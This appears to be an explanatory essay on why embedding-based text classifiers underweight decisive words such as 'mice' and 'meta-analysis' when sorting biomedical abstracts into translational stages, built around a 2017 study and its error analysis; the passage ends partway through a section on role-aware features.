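# Why text classifiers built on pretrained language representations miss decisive words such as "meta-analysis" and "mice"

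## How a text classifier turns words into a decision

Text classification assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters classify emails, and evaluators of medical research classify abstracts to see how far the work a programme supports has moved from the laboratory towards patients. The evaluators use the translational stages T0 to T4, which run from basic and animal research (T0) through clinical trials (T1 and T2) to practice and population health (T3 and T4).

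One way to automate the sorting is to write rules by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a rule that classes a text as positive if "love" appears in it without "don't" in front. Such rules break easily because usage changes and words interact in ways the writer did not foresee. The usual alternative is supervised learning, in which people label a set of example documents and an algorithm adjusts a formula until its outputs match the labels.

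Human coders, the people who assign those labels by following written definitions or a checklist, still work with something close to hand-written rules. A study in mice is not a clinical trial, so a coder who meets the word "mice" often needs to read no further. "Mice" is here a rule-like cue: a word or phrase whose presence is enough, or nearly enough, for a human coder to assign the class. "Meta-analysis", the name for a study that pools the results of earlier studies, is another. Major, Surkis and Aphinyanaphongs (2017), in *Utility of General and Specific Word Embeddings for Classifying Translational Stages*, reported that classifiers built on ready-made word vectors misplaced abstracts in which these two words should have settled the matter. To see how that can happen, it helps to follow one word through the machinery. Here is an invented abstract:

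> We randomised 40 mice with high blood pressure to the drug or a placebo for eight weeks. Treatment lowered blood pressure and was well tolerated.

Changing only the word "mice" to "patients" would make the text describe a small clinical trial. In the simplest version of the task, a classifier has to output whether the abstract belongs to T0.

### A weight for every word

A bag of words describes a document only by which words it contains and how often. The invented abstract has 25 words. "Blood" and "pressure" get a count of two, 21 other words get a count of one, and the rest of the vocabulary gets zero. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, multiplies each count x by a weight w for that word, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

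z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1. If z is above zero, the probability is above one half, and the classifier outputs T0.

Training sets the weights. Suppose it gives "mice" a weight of 5.0, "randomised" −1.0, "placebo" −1.2, "tolerated" −0.8 and the other words zero, and sets the constant to −0.5. Then z is 1.5, the probability of T0 is 0.82, and the classifier labels the abstract correctly. If the weight for "mice" were 2.0 and everything else stayed the same, z would be −1.5, the probability would be 0.18, and the classifier would mistake the abstract for a trial. A bag-of-words classifier can therefore approximate the coder's rule, but the formula does not mark any word as decisive. "Mice" reliably determines the class only if its weight exceeds the total that the other words in an abstract can contribute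 against it.

Most systems use tf-idf weighting (term frequency–inverse document frequency) because raw counts give a lot of weight to words like "the". Tf-idf multiplies a word's count by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word. The factor is often the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 abstracts, a word that occurs in all of them gets a factor of log 1, which is 0, and a word that occurs in 100 gets log 10, which is 1 in base ten. The factor is calculated without the labels, so a rare word gets a high factor whether or not it is related to the class.

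Major and colleagues name two familiar limits of this approach. It discards word order, so the counts alone cannot show whether the mice belong to this study or to an earlier one. It also treats words with related meanings, such as their example of "strong" and "powerful", as unrelated. For the invented abstract, the example would be "mice", "mouse" and "murine", which each need a separate weight and therefore enough labelled examples to learn it.

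### Words as vectors

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for a word, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. It is one kind of pretrained representation, meaning a vector for a word or text learned from a large unlabelled corpus before anyone sets the classification task. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, the best-known method, which has two modes. Continuous bag of words (CBOW) averages the vectors of the words around a gap and adjusts them until the average predicts the missing word; four words on each side worked best. In the invented abstract, it would have to predict "mice" from "We randomised 40" and "with high blood pressure". Skip-gram does the reverse, starting from "mice" and predicting the surrounding words one at a time, sampling the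 distant ones less often. Neither mode uses definitions or class labels. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors because similar vectors lead to similar predictions.

The two modes produce vectors with different strengths. Mikolov and colleagues tested both on analogy questions, using the same training data and vectors of 640 numbers. Skip-gram answered 55% of the questions about meaning (capital cities, currencies) and CBOW 24%. On grammatical questions, which included the plural pair "mouse" and "mice", CBOW led by 64% to 59%. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), a thesis, attributes part of the difference to CBOW's averaging of the context words, which favours frequent words, while skip-gram handles each pair of word and neighbour separately and does better with rare ones. Technical terms are mostly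 rare, so the choice may well matter for them. Skip-gram is still in use, and *Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications* (2026) describes a tagging system that runs on its vectors.

Embeddings represent individual words, but a classifier needs a representation of the whole document. Pooling produces one by combining the vectors of all tokens (words or pieces of words) into a single vector. The simplest way to pool is to take the average. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes fastText, which averages the word vectors and passes the result to a linear classifier. FastText was often nearly as accurate as deep networks, and it trained in seconds where they took minutes to days. In the invented abstract, "mice" accounts for one twenty-fifth of the average.

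This second classifier is closer to the bag of words than it looks. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved it with one line of algebra. Let x₁ to x_N be the vectors of the N words in a document and B the matrix of the linear classifier. Multiplying the average by B gives the same result as multiplying every word vector by B first and averaging afterwards:

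B · (1/N) Σ xᵢ = (1/N) Σ (B xᵢ)

The product B xᵢ is a list of scores, one per class, that depends only on the word. Each word therefore has its own class scores, as in a bag of words, and the document's scores are the mean of its words' scores.

In a bag of words with a vocabulary of 10,000, each word's score is a separate weight that training can set independently. If the embeddings stay fixed and are 200 numbers long, training can set only 200 weights per class, and these determine the scores of all 10,000 words. "Mice" then tends to get a score similar to that of any word whose vector lies nearby. This helps with "rats", which needs no labelled examples of its own, but hurts if the nearby word is "patients". Training the vectors along with the classifier weakens this link between scores. Joulin and colleagues observed that word vectors learned in this way average into good sentence representations,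 unlike those that word2vec learns without labels.

### One vector read out of a transformer

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaces the plain average with attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) defines attention as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the text. Each token starts as a vector combined with a code for its position, so that word order counts. From each vector the network computes three more, called a query, a key and a value. To update the token "tolerated", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the text, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that add up to one. The new vector for "tolerated" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the key of "mice" matches the query well, "mice" might get a weight of 0.6 instead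 of the 0.04 it would get in a plain average, and the new vector would then contain information about who did the tolerating. The original design runs eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, because a single head would average different relations together.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, turned this design into a general-purpose classifier. They pretrained a transformer on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia by selecting 15% of the tokens, masking most of those, and training the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. This resembles CBOW, but with many layers of attention instead of an average. BERT also puts a special marker in front of every text and uses the last layer's vector at that position as a summary of the document. Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on labelled examples of the task,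 adds a small output layer to this summary vector and adjusts all the parameters together. In the smaller of the two BERT models, the summary vector has 768 numbers, so a two-class decision adds 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million.

Devlin and colleagues warn that the summary vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the output layer receives only this vector, so *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) describes it as having to carry all the necessary information from the entire input. "Mice" can affect the decision only to the extent that twelve layers of attention carry it into the vector's 768 numbers. The design allows the word to have far more influence than its one-in-25 share, or hardly any. Classifiers of this kind are still used every day alongside large language models, which can also produce a label on request. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's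 Guide to System 1 Models*, gives a time of 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for specialised decision models, and half a second to five seconds for a large language model.

### How to score a classifier

Suppose 20 of 100 abstracts are T0, and a classifier flags 25 as T0 and is right about 15 of them. Its precision, the share of flagged abstracts that are T0, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of T0 abstracts that it flagged, is 15/20, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here it is 0.67, which is closer to the lower of the two, as the harmonic mean always is when they differ.

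The same calculation works for a single cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a surface pattern by its precision, the probability of the class given the pattern, and its coverage, the probability of the pattern given the class. If "mice" occurs in 12 of the 20 T0 abstracts and in one of the other 80, its precision is 0.92 and its coverage is 0.60. A rule-like cue needs a precision near one, but its coverage can be modest, since many animal studies use rats or zebrafish instead of mice.

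Precision, recall and F1 depend on the threshold for flagging, but AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of the class above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 20 members and 80 non-members, there are 1,600 pairs to rank. A classifier that ranks 19 of the T0 abstracts above all 80 non-members but puts the mouse trial last gets 1,520 pairs right, for an AUC of 0.95. A classifier can therefore have an excellent AUC and still rank last the one abstract that a coder would have found easiest.

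### Too much weight on one word, or too little

Researchers usually call such failures shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails when the data shift, because it relies on something that accompanies the class without defining it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups under this term problems that different fields had called dataset bias, the Clever Hans effect or, in animal psychology, unintended cue learning. In its best-known example, an image classifier recognises cows on grass but fails on cows at the beach, because it relied heavily on the grass. Ordinary test sets do not expose this problem because they come from the same source as the training data, so their cows also stand on grass. Distinguishing the shortcut from the intended rule requires data that differ systematically from the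 training set.

In text, a shortcut is typically a single word. Geirhos and colleagues cite a case where BERT picked the right line of argument more often than chance by detecting the word "not". Ravuru and Srivastava start from the word "never", which raises the odds of the label "contradiction" by a factor of 2.86 in a large collection of sentence pairs. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, study a training method for suppressing such cues, among which they mention dialect markers. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, call shortcuts made of words a prominent failure mode of language models. The concern in all this work is that a classifier relies too much on one word.

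The problem is reversed with "mice", because the decision should rest on that single word and a classifier gives it too little weight. The general definition still fits, but here the surrounding words are the misleading ones. "Randomised", "placebo" and "well tolerated" accompany clinical trials, so a rule based on them works except when a mouse experiment is written up in the style of a trial. This is a plausible explanation for the errors in the 2017 study, but it is an inference that Major and colleagues did not test.

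Neural classifiers can learn a one-word rule, so an inability to do so does not explain why they miss decisive words. Bastings and colleagues inserted made-up tokens into film reviews and online comments, labelled the altered texts by those tokens alone, and added them to the ordinary training data. In some versions one token determined the label, and in others the label depended on two tokens together or on their order. The researchers trained BERT and an older kind of network that started from pretrained word embeddings, and both could adjust their word vectors during training. On new texts containing the tokens, both models were at least 99.7% accurate in every version. These rules were easier to learn than one for "mice", however, because the made-up tokens had no earlier meaning and the rules had no exceptions. An abstract about a trial in patients may well mention earlier work in mice,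 so a classifier that relied on that word alone would be using an unreliable shortcut.

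## The 2017 study that found the problem

Major and colleagues came across the misplaced mouse study while testing whether pretrained word vectors would improve a tool for evaluating the Clinical and Translational Science Awards. The US National Institutes of Health has used this programme to support more than sixty medical institutions since 2006, with the aim of moving findings from the laboratory to patients faster. To measure whether the programme does this, evaluators need to know the translational stage of every publication it supported, and by August 2015 there were more than 40,000.

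In *Classifying publications from the clinical and translational science award program*, Surkis, Hogle and colleagues (2016) wrote a checklist for human coders and trained bag-of-words classifiers on the resulting labels. Major, Surkis and Aphinyanaphongs then repeated the work with more labels and with word vectors. The mouse study is one of nine articles in an error analysis near the end of their paper.

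### The labels and the classifiers

The 2017 data consist of 542 abstracts from MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical articles, with 281 in T0, 109 in T1/T2 and 152 in T3/T4. The researchers merged the later stages in pairs because examples of each were scarce. Even the merged T1/T2 class accounted for only 18 of 186 codings in the initial random sample, so Surkis and colleagues drew a second batch exclusively from articles with at least one search term typical of T1 and T2 work. In that batch, 46 of 164 abstracts were T1/T2. The other 118, 56 of them T0, contain such a term without belonging to the class. The classifiers therefore had some chance to learn that an abstract can use the vocabulary of clinical research without describing a clinical study.

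The origin of some labels is unclear. Major and colleagues count 542 articles by adding 156 new ones to the 386 that coders had worked through in 2016. But Surkis and colleagues left 37 of those 386 out of their training set because the coders could not agree on them, and they placed another 30 outside the translational stages. The total is correct only if someone later assigned these 67 articles to one of the three classes, and their labels would then be among the least certain in the collection.

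The researchers evaluated the classifiers with five-fold cross-validation. They split the abstracts into five parts of about 108, trained each classifier on four parts and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. They calculated the AUC for each class and averaged it over the five rounds.

Four of the classifiers were baselines that used a bag of words with tf-idf weighting. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each word as if the words occurred independently. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Bayesian logistic regression is the logistic regression described in the previous section with a prior that favors small weights.

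The remaining eight were all the same fastText classifier, started from eight different sets of pretrained vectors. Without pretrained vectors, fastText had to learn its own from the 542 abstracts, about 144,000 words, and did no better than chance. Five of the sets were ready-made, trained on Google News, on Wikipedia, on biomedical articles from PubMed with and without Wikipedia, and on Freebase, a collaboratively built database of facts. Major and colleagues trained the other three on the titles and abstracts of 10.5 million MEDLINE articles, 1.67 billion words in total. They used CBOW for one, skip-gram for another, and fastText's version of skip-gram, which also learns vectors for sequences of letters inside words, for the third.

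The table gives the mean AUC in per cent, so that 50 is chance.

| Type | Classifier or vectors | T0 | T1/T2 | T3/T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Naive Bayes | 95.0 | 81.6 | 90.6 |
| Bag of words | Support vector machine | 94.8 | 73.2 | 87.3 |
| Bag of words | Random forest | 94.8 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Bag of words | Bayesian logistic regression | **96.1** | 85.7 | 92.6 |
| Ready-made vectors | Freebase (skip-gram) | 94.1 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
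| Ready-made vectors | Google News (CBOW) | 94.7 | 85.9 | 91.3 |
| Ready-made vectors | PubMed (skip-gram) | 94.6 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| Ready-made vectors | PubMed and Wikipedia (skip-gram) | 94.6 | 86.4 | 91.1 |
| Ready-made vectors | Wikipedia (fastText) | 95.5 | 88.1 | 92.2 |
| Custom vectors | CBOW | 94.2 | 87.6 | 90.2 |
| Custom vectors | Skip-gram | 95.5 | **88.6** | **92.8** |
| Custom vectors | fastText | 95.4 | 88.1 | 92.7 |

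The custom skip-gram vectors scored highest on T1/T2 and T3/T4, but they beat the publicly available Wikipedia vectors by only about half a point. Training the custom vectors took about nine hours on 28 processor cores. On T1/T2, their AUC ranged from 84.7 to 91.9 across the individual folds, and that of the Wikipedia vectors from 85.3 to 91.1. Variation of this size is unsurprising because a fold contains only about 22 T1/T2 abstracts. The custom vectors also had an advantage because the researchers had chosen their length (200 numbers) and context window (five words) in an earlier search for the settings that did best on this same task.

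### Why plain logistic regression won on T0

The word "mice" should be a strong sign of class T0, and the best result on T0 came from a classifier without word vectors. Major and colleagues call this surprising. In a 2018 revision, they suggest that some words are so indicative of T0 that embeddings only add noise, and that abstracts may be too terse for the general language patterns that embeddings capture. Surkis and colleagues made a similar guess in 2016 to explain why naive Bayes, their weakest method, trailed the others by so little on T0.

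The details of the logistic regression fit the first suggestion. In the 2016 work it used a Laplace prior, which assumes that most weights are close to zero and a few are large. A classifier trained this way tends to rely on a small number of strongly predictive words, which is closer to what a coder does than averaging a few hundred vectors. The 2017 classifier came from the same family of software and may have had the same prior. If it did, it would be well suited to a class with a handful of telltale words.

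A less interesting explanation is that the 2016 classifiers used more than titles and abstracts. Surkis and colleagues also gave them the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), standard terms that indexers attach to each article, and treated a word in the headings as a separate feature from the same word in the abstract. The National Library of Medicine's *Check Tags* requires indexers to tag any article that discusses an animal with "Animal" and the species, such as mice or rats. A classifier that receives these headings does not have to infer from the text that a study used mice, because an indexer has already recorded it.

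The 2017 baselines may have received the headings, while the fastText classifiers probably did not. Major and colleagues describe the baselines' preprocessing as identical to that of the earlier study, which, taken literally, includes the headings. They built their own vectors from titles and abstracts only, and they describe their labelled data as abstracts. This isn't conclusive, but logistic regression leads the best vectors on T0 by 0.6 points, and a few dozen animal studies identified as such in the headings could easily account for that. Until someone repeats the comparison with the same input for every classifier, the result is weak evidence that word vectors dilute decisive words.

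More labeled articles may also have helped. In 2016, the same method reached an AUC of only 0.92 on T0 when trained on 349 articles. The rise to 0.96 is larger than any gap between the vector sets on T0, although the two collections differ in more than size. For example, the 2016 collection included articles that fitted none of the stages.

### Nine misplaced articles

To see how the choice of vectors changed individual decisions, Major and colleagues ranked the abstracts in one test fold by the probability that each fastText classifier gave them for one class. They then drew each abstract as a line across the eight rankings. Three classes and five folds make fifteen such plots. The paper contains two, T1/T2 in the second fold and T3/T4 in the first, and the nine articles come from these.

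The plots omit the four baselines. This seriously weakens the case for blaming the vectors, because it is quite possible that logistic regression misplaced the same mouse study.

The researchers acknowledge that ranks can misrepresent differences in probability. Two abstracts with very different probabilities can be adjacent in a ranking, and abstracts with nearly equal probabilities can be dozens of places apart. The researchers chose ranks anyway because the classifiers' probabilities were not reliable enough to compare directly.

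The claim about decisive words comes from two of the nine articles, A1 and A2. A1 describes a meta-analysis, so the coders had labelled it T3/T4, but the classifiers leaned moderately to strongly towards T1/T2. The mistake is understandable because many meta-analyses pool clinical trials and their abstracts use a lot of trial vocabulary. A2 describes a study in mice and had the label T0, but the classifiers leaned towards T3/T4.

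The second error is surprising because the invented abstract in the previous section, a mouse experiment written up like a clinical trial, would suggest a mistake toward T1/T2. A2 was instead placed beyond the clinical trials, among studies of medical practice and population health. Something in the abstract must have resembled such work, but Major and colleagues do not say what. They observe that a human coder would have needed only the word "mice", and conclude that the models do not learn rules in which any mention of a term determines the class.

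Two articles are too few to support such a broad conclusion. The paper does not report how many abstracts mention mice or how many of those the classifiers placed correctly. The classifiers' AUC on T0 was above 94 with every set of vectors, so they must have placed most laboratory research well, and mouse studies presumably make up a good part of it. A2 may therefore be a rare exception. The researchers also did not check which words drove the decisions, for instance by deleting "mice" from A2 and running the classifier again. If the probability of T0 had then dropped sharply, that would have shown that the classifier did use the word but the rest of the abstract outweighed it.

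The B articles show nearly the reverse problem. B1 and B2 both reuse data from earlier randomised controlled trials, so the coders classed them as T3/T4. Their abstracts describe those trials at length, and all eight classifiers placed them firmly in T1/T2. Surkis and colleagues had identified "randomized controlled trial" as common in T1/T2 and uncommon elsewhere, so it looks like a rule-like cue. Here it described where the data came from and misled the classifiers. Major and colleagues attribute this to the models' inability to separate earlier work from the current contribution. They see no simple fix, because biomedical authors write about both in the past tense.

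The three C articles are borderline by the researchers' own account. Coders had put all three in T1/T2, and every model rated T3/T4 higher:

- C1 is a small randomised trial, but its participants were low-income African-American women and it dealt with drug use, a subject more common in T3/T4.
- C2 compares imaging with pathology assessments, using data from a randomised trial.
- C3 is a small observational study of whether a rescue treatment for newborns is safe. It relied on a retrospective review of patient charts, which is typical of T3/T4.

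Major and colleagues suggest that C2 drifted towards T3/T4 because its abstract describes a trial and its participants, yet they also give the description of a trial as the reason B1 and B2 drifted towards T1/T2. Both explanations could be right if other words in the abstracts made the difference, but the same feature cannot on its own explain errors in opposite directions. These explanations, like the one for A1 and A2, are plausible, but they were made after the fact by people who knew the correct label and could see the wrong one.

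The last two articles, D1 and D2, concern the Freebase vectors, which had the lowest AUC of the eight sets in all three classes. D1 is a T3/T4 study of how electronic health records spread under an incentive scheme. The other models gave it a probability below 0.01% for T1/T2, but the Freebase model gave it 28% and ranked it 44 places higher than the next model did. D2 is a T3/T4 study of existing nurse surveys. Most models gave it a T3/T4 probability of 65 to 85%. The Freebase model gave it 55%, which is still above half, but ranked it 38 places lower than the next-lowest model did, so a modest difference in probability can produce a large difference in rank. Major and colleagues suspect that a database of facts does not contain enough varied text to teach the meanings of biomedical words. These errors come from one poor set of vectors and have little to do with decisive words.

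### Good scores, bad on mice

Of the eight sets of vectors, the two custom skip-gram sets did worst on A1 and A2, while custom CBOW did quite well on both. In the table, however, custom skip-gram beat CBOW in all three classes.

These results are consistent, as a rough calculation shows. A test fold has about 30 abstracts in T3/T4 and 78 outside it, which makes 2,340 pairs. A classifier that ranks one mouse study above all 30 T3/T4 abstracts gets 30 of these pairs wrong, which lowers its AUC by 1.3 points in that fold and by about 0.3 points in the five-fold average. Custom skip-gram led CBOW by 2.6 points on T3/T4, so it could have ranked A2 as badly as possible and kept almost all of that lead. Similarly, the worst possible error on A1 would have lowered its T1/T2 score by about 0.2 points, and its lead there was one point.

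So an evaluator who picked the vectors with the best AUC would have picked the ones that failed on the abstracts a coder finds easiest. It is less clear whether skip-gram is generally worse with decisive words. Major and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture of the two methods but don't explain how it would arise. CBOW's advantage with common words might explain the result for "mice", which is very common in biomedical abstracts. It doesn't obviously explain the result for "meta-analysis", which is rarer and which their preprocessing probably split in two when it stripped the punctuation. Training word vectors also involves a good deal of chance, and the study compared only one set of vectors per method on two articles, so a second training run might have reversed the result.

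### Whether training could move the word vectors

Fixed vectors would neatly explain A2, because with them the classifier has to give similar scores to words that lie close together. The paper calls the vectors "pretrained" and describes building the classifier on top of them, which sounds as if they were not updated during training.

If the researchers' copy of fastText worked like the published one, the pretrained vectors did not stay fixed during training. The source code from Facebook, where fastText originated, copies the supplied vectors into the table it would otherwise fill with random numbers. After each training text, the code corrects the vector of every word in that text. fastText's *List of options* includes a setting for supplying pretrained vectors but none for freezing them. Training could therefore move the vector for "mice" away from its neighbours, while a word that never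 occurred in the labelled abstracts kept its original vector.

The classifier could in principle learn a separate score for "mice", but it had little opportunity to do so. FastText divides each correction to the word vectors by the number of words in the text. The labelled abstracts average 265 words, so a single mention of "mice" in an abstract of that length receives 1/265 of the correction. The correction also depends on the classifier's weights, which start at zero, so the first text doesn't move any word vectors. By default fastText goes through the training texts five times, which for about 430 abstracts means little more than 2,000 small steps. Major and colleagues used the defaults for settings they didn't mention when they built their vectors. If they did the same for the classifier, most words probably ended up near where pretraining had put them. The classifier's failure to beat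 chance when it started from random vectors also suggests that training moved the vectors very little.

Major and colleagues suggest training on more animal studies, or adding documents made of simple sentences that describe animal studies or meta-analyses. In a document containing only "We studied mice", the decisive word would receive a third of the correction, compared with less than half a per cent in an average abstract. They did not try this, so the paper contains no evidence on whether A1 and A2 would have moved to the right class, or on what would have happened to the abstracts around them. B1 and B2 are a reason for some caution, because the models misclassified them by responding strongly to exactly the kind of phrase that such sentences would train them to recognise.

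## Whether the keyword really settles the label

Adding simple sentences about mice and meta-analyses to the training data makes sense only if those words determine the class. Major and colleagues assume that "mice" puts a text in T0 and "meta-analysis" puts it in T3/T4. But the checklist the coders used supports the claim about "mice" much better than the claim about "meta-analysis".

### What the coders had to decide

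Surkis and colleagues published a checklist of 34 yes-or-no questions, each tied to one stage. Item 1 is "Does the research involve use of animals?", and a yes means T0, so the mouse study A2 is an easy case.

A meta-analysis can fall under either of two items. Item 9 covers systematic reviews (reviews that search the literature by a stated method) and meta-analyses of research into correlations or mechanisms, and a yes means T0. Item 28 covers reviews of interventions or diagnoses, and anything else that could lead directly to practice guidelines, and a yes means T3. So a meta-analysis of forty studies linking a gene variant to high blood pressure is T0, while a meta-analysis of forty trials of a blood-pressure drug is T3. A coder who sees "meta-analysis" still has to check what kind of research it pools. A1 was labelled T3/T4, so it presumably pooled research on treatments or diagnoses.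 A classifier that had learned the rule Major and colleagues describe would have labelled A1 correctly but mislabelled the gene meta-analysis.

The coders had disagreed about how to label systematic reviews. Some wanted all of them in T3, and others thought the label should depend on the topic or the intent of the research under review. They settled on T3 only for reviews that could lead to a practice guideline. More generally, Surkis and colleagues write that the group reached agreement by giving up generalisations about types of research, such as "T0 is animal research", and looking at what the research was for and how people could use its results.

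That is odd, because item 1 looks a lot like it. A possible explanation is that the generalisation fails mainly in the other direction. T0 includes much more than animal work. Items 2 to 9 cover studies of cells and proteins, genome-wide association studies, prototypes of medical devices, and research on people that explores how a disease works but tests no treatment. The coders disagreed most about whether research on people could be T0 at all. The word "mice" is therefore strong evidence for T0, but its absence is only weak evidence against it.

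Item 1 also concerns the use of animals, which is narrower than "any mention". Even use can be ambiguous. A trial in which therapy dogs visit hospital patients uses animals, but most coders would probably class it by its effect on the patients. The published checklist gives no order of precedence for an article that fits items from two stages, and one article in the training set is in both T0 and T1.

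### How far the coders agreed

The coders first worked from written definitions alone. In three pilot rounds, each with seven to ten sets of codes, all coders agreed on at most 14% of the articles, and all but one coder agreed on at most 25%. With the checklist, these figures rose to 31% and 67%.

Unanimity among so many people is a hard test, so 31% is less bad than it looks. If eight coders each independently pick the correct stage 86% of the time, all eight will be right on 30% of the articles (0.86⁸), and at least seven will be right on 69%. Both numbers are close to the checklist's results.

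Coders from two institutions classified each of the 386 training articles and agreed on 64%. Of the 139 disagreements, 34 were between T0 and T1/T2 and 33 were between T0 and T3/T4, so nearly half were about whether the article was T0. In 32 cases, at least one coder thought the article lay outside the translational stages. The lead author acted as a third coder and resolved 103 of the 139 disagreements.

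It's unclear how much of this disagreement involved animal studies, because the coders noted the checklist item behind each choice but the paper does not report agreement by item. Many of the disputes about T0 may have concerned research on people, where the definitions had caused the most trouble. Still, for more than a third of the articles, no single word can have settled the label for both coders.

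### One meaning, several roles

Major and colleagues also argue that keyword rules should work because biomedical language is so specialised that certain words or phrases can have only one meaning.

There is decent evidence that words keep one meaning within a text. For *One Sense Per Discourse*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) showed five judges pairs of lines that contained the same noun, using nine ambiguous nouns such as "antenna" (part of an insect or a radio aerial). The majority found that the noun had the same meaning in both lines for 51 of the 54 pairs (94%) whose lines came from the same encyclopedia article. Assuming that 60% of words are unambiguous, the researchers estimated that the figure for words in general is 98%. Yarowsky's *One Sense Per Collocation* found that neighbouring words are a similarly good guide to meaning. For words with two senses, certain kinds of neighbour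 identified the right one with 90 to 99% accuracy.

Meanings vary more between fields. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) studied this variation in 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields in *Words as Gatekeepers*. A language model predicted five substitutes for each occurrence of a common word, and the researchers grouped substitutes that tended to appear together into senses. "Root" had a dental sense, with substitutes such as "crown" and "tooth", and a botanical one, with "plant" and "tree". "Bias" had distinct senses in statistics, optoelectronics, cognitive psychology and climatology. A collection restricted to medical research avoids much of this ambiguity, but not all. *Sublanguage Terms* notes that even a dictionary of biology gave two senses for "linear".

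So the claim about meaning is roughly right for a word like "mice". The trouble is that a word with a fixed meaning can still do different jobs in a text. Here are three invented sentences:

- We gave the drug to 40 mice.
- The drug had lowered blood pressure in mice, so we gave it to 40 patients.
- We reviewed 40 trials of the drug and excluded studies in mice.

"Mice" has the same sense in all three sentences, but its role differs. It names the subjects of the study in the first sentence, the subjects of an earlier study in the second, and an exclusion criterion in the third. Only the first sentence justifies a yes to item 1. The role can change from one sentence to the next within an abstract, so a word's tendency to keep one sense throughout a text doesn't help. The same problem occurs in articles B1 and B2, where "randomized controlled trial" describes the source of the data.

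Medical indexing depends on the same distinction. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues, 2026) separates the designs an article discusses from the design it has. The Medical Subject Headings make this separation for clinical trials by including a separate heading, "Clinical Trials as Topic", for articles about trials. They have no equivalent for cross-sectional studies, which examine a group at one point in time. Indexers apply "Cross-Sectional Studies" both to studies with that design and to systematic reviews that include such studies, so a search for the heading returns both.

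### What goes wrong when an animal word appears

The best measurement of how often roles cause errors comes from a study of a search filter. People who compile systematic reviews of medical treatments often exclude every record that has an animal heading but no human heading. Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025) checked how many human studies this removes in *Filtering failure*. They ran a standard search for randomised trials published in 2021 and 2022 and read the records that the filter removed. This sample is useful here because it consists largely of abstracts that combine animal headings with clinical trial vocabulary.

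Human indexers chose the headings for some records, an algorithm chose them for others, and a person reviewed the algorithm's choices for the rest. The algorithm looked for subject terms, synonyms and trigger phrases in the title and abstract and took their position and frequency into account, so it was fairly close to a keyword rule. Of the 4,865 records it had indexed on its own, 205 (4.2%) were human studies, compared with 2.3% with human review and 2.2% with fully manual indexing. The relative gap was much wider for randomised trials in a clinical setting, at 1.38% for the algorithm and 0.20% for manual indexing.

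Askin and colleagues then read the abstracts of the wrongly excluded studies to look for possible reasons. The table lists the four that concern the keyword's sense and role.

| Possible reason for the animal heading | Algorithm alone (205 studies) | Algorithm with human review (69) | Manual (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article includes an animal study | 87 | 43 | 28 |
| The abstract mentions earlier animal work | 32 | 4 | 0 |
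| The abstract mentions excluding animals | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| An animal word has another sense ("click a mouse") | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Confusion about roles (the second and third rows) accounts for 35 of the algorithm's errors, and confusion about senses for five. Human indexers made no role errors in this sample. The reasons are the reviewers' best guesses, but the contrast is large and fits the idea that people use the surrounding text to work out whose mice an abstract refers to.

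The 4.2% figure probably overstates how often an animal heading would mislead someone looking for T0. Askin and colleagues counted research on human cells as human research, and the checklist also puts it in T0. Many of the 87 articles that include an animal study would also get a yes to item 1. But the filter excludes articles with a heading for humans. Searching for the word "mice" alone doesn't exclude them, so it is likely to be less reliable than the filter.

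The National Library of Medicine replaced this algorithm with a neural network in 2024. In the library's own tests, the new system reached an F1 score of 96% for the human heading and 92% for the animal heading. As of mid-2026, Smalheiser and colleagues knew of no independent measurement of its accuracy.

### Giving a word a separate weight for each role

If the role matters, a classifier should do better when it receives the role along with the word. *Improving reference prioritisation with PICO recognition* (Brockmeier, Ju and colleagues, 2019) tested this on abstract screening, the stage of a systematic review when reviewers decide which abstracts are relevant. PICO stands for population, intervention, comparator and outcome, the parts into which reviewers usually break a clinical question. The researchers trained a neural network on abstracts in which people had marked these parts, with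 comparators counted as interventions, then ran it on the abstracts of 20 systematic reviews.

Their screening classifier was a logistic regression on a bag of words. They added three more bags, one each for the words that the network had marked as population, intervention or outcome. A word such as "migraine" could then have one weight for appearing anywhere and an additional weight for describing the patients.

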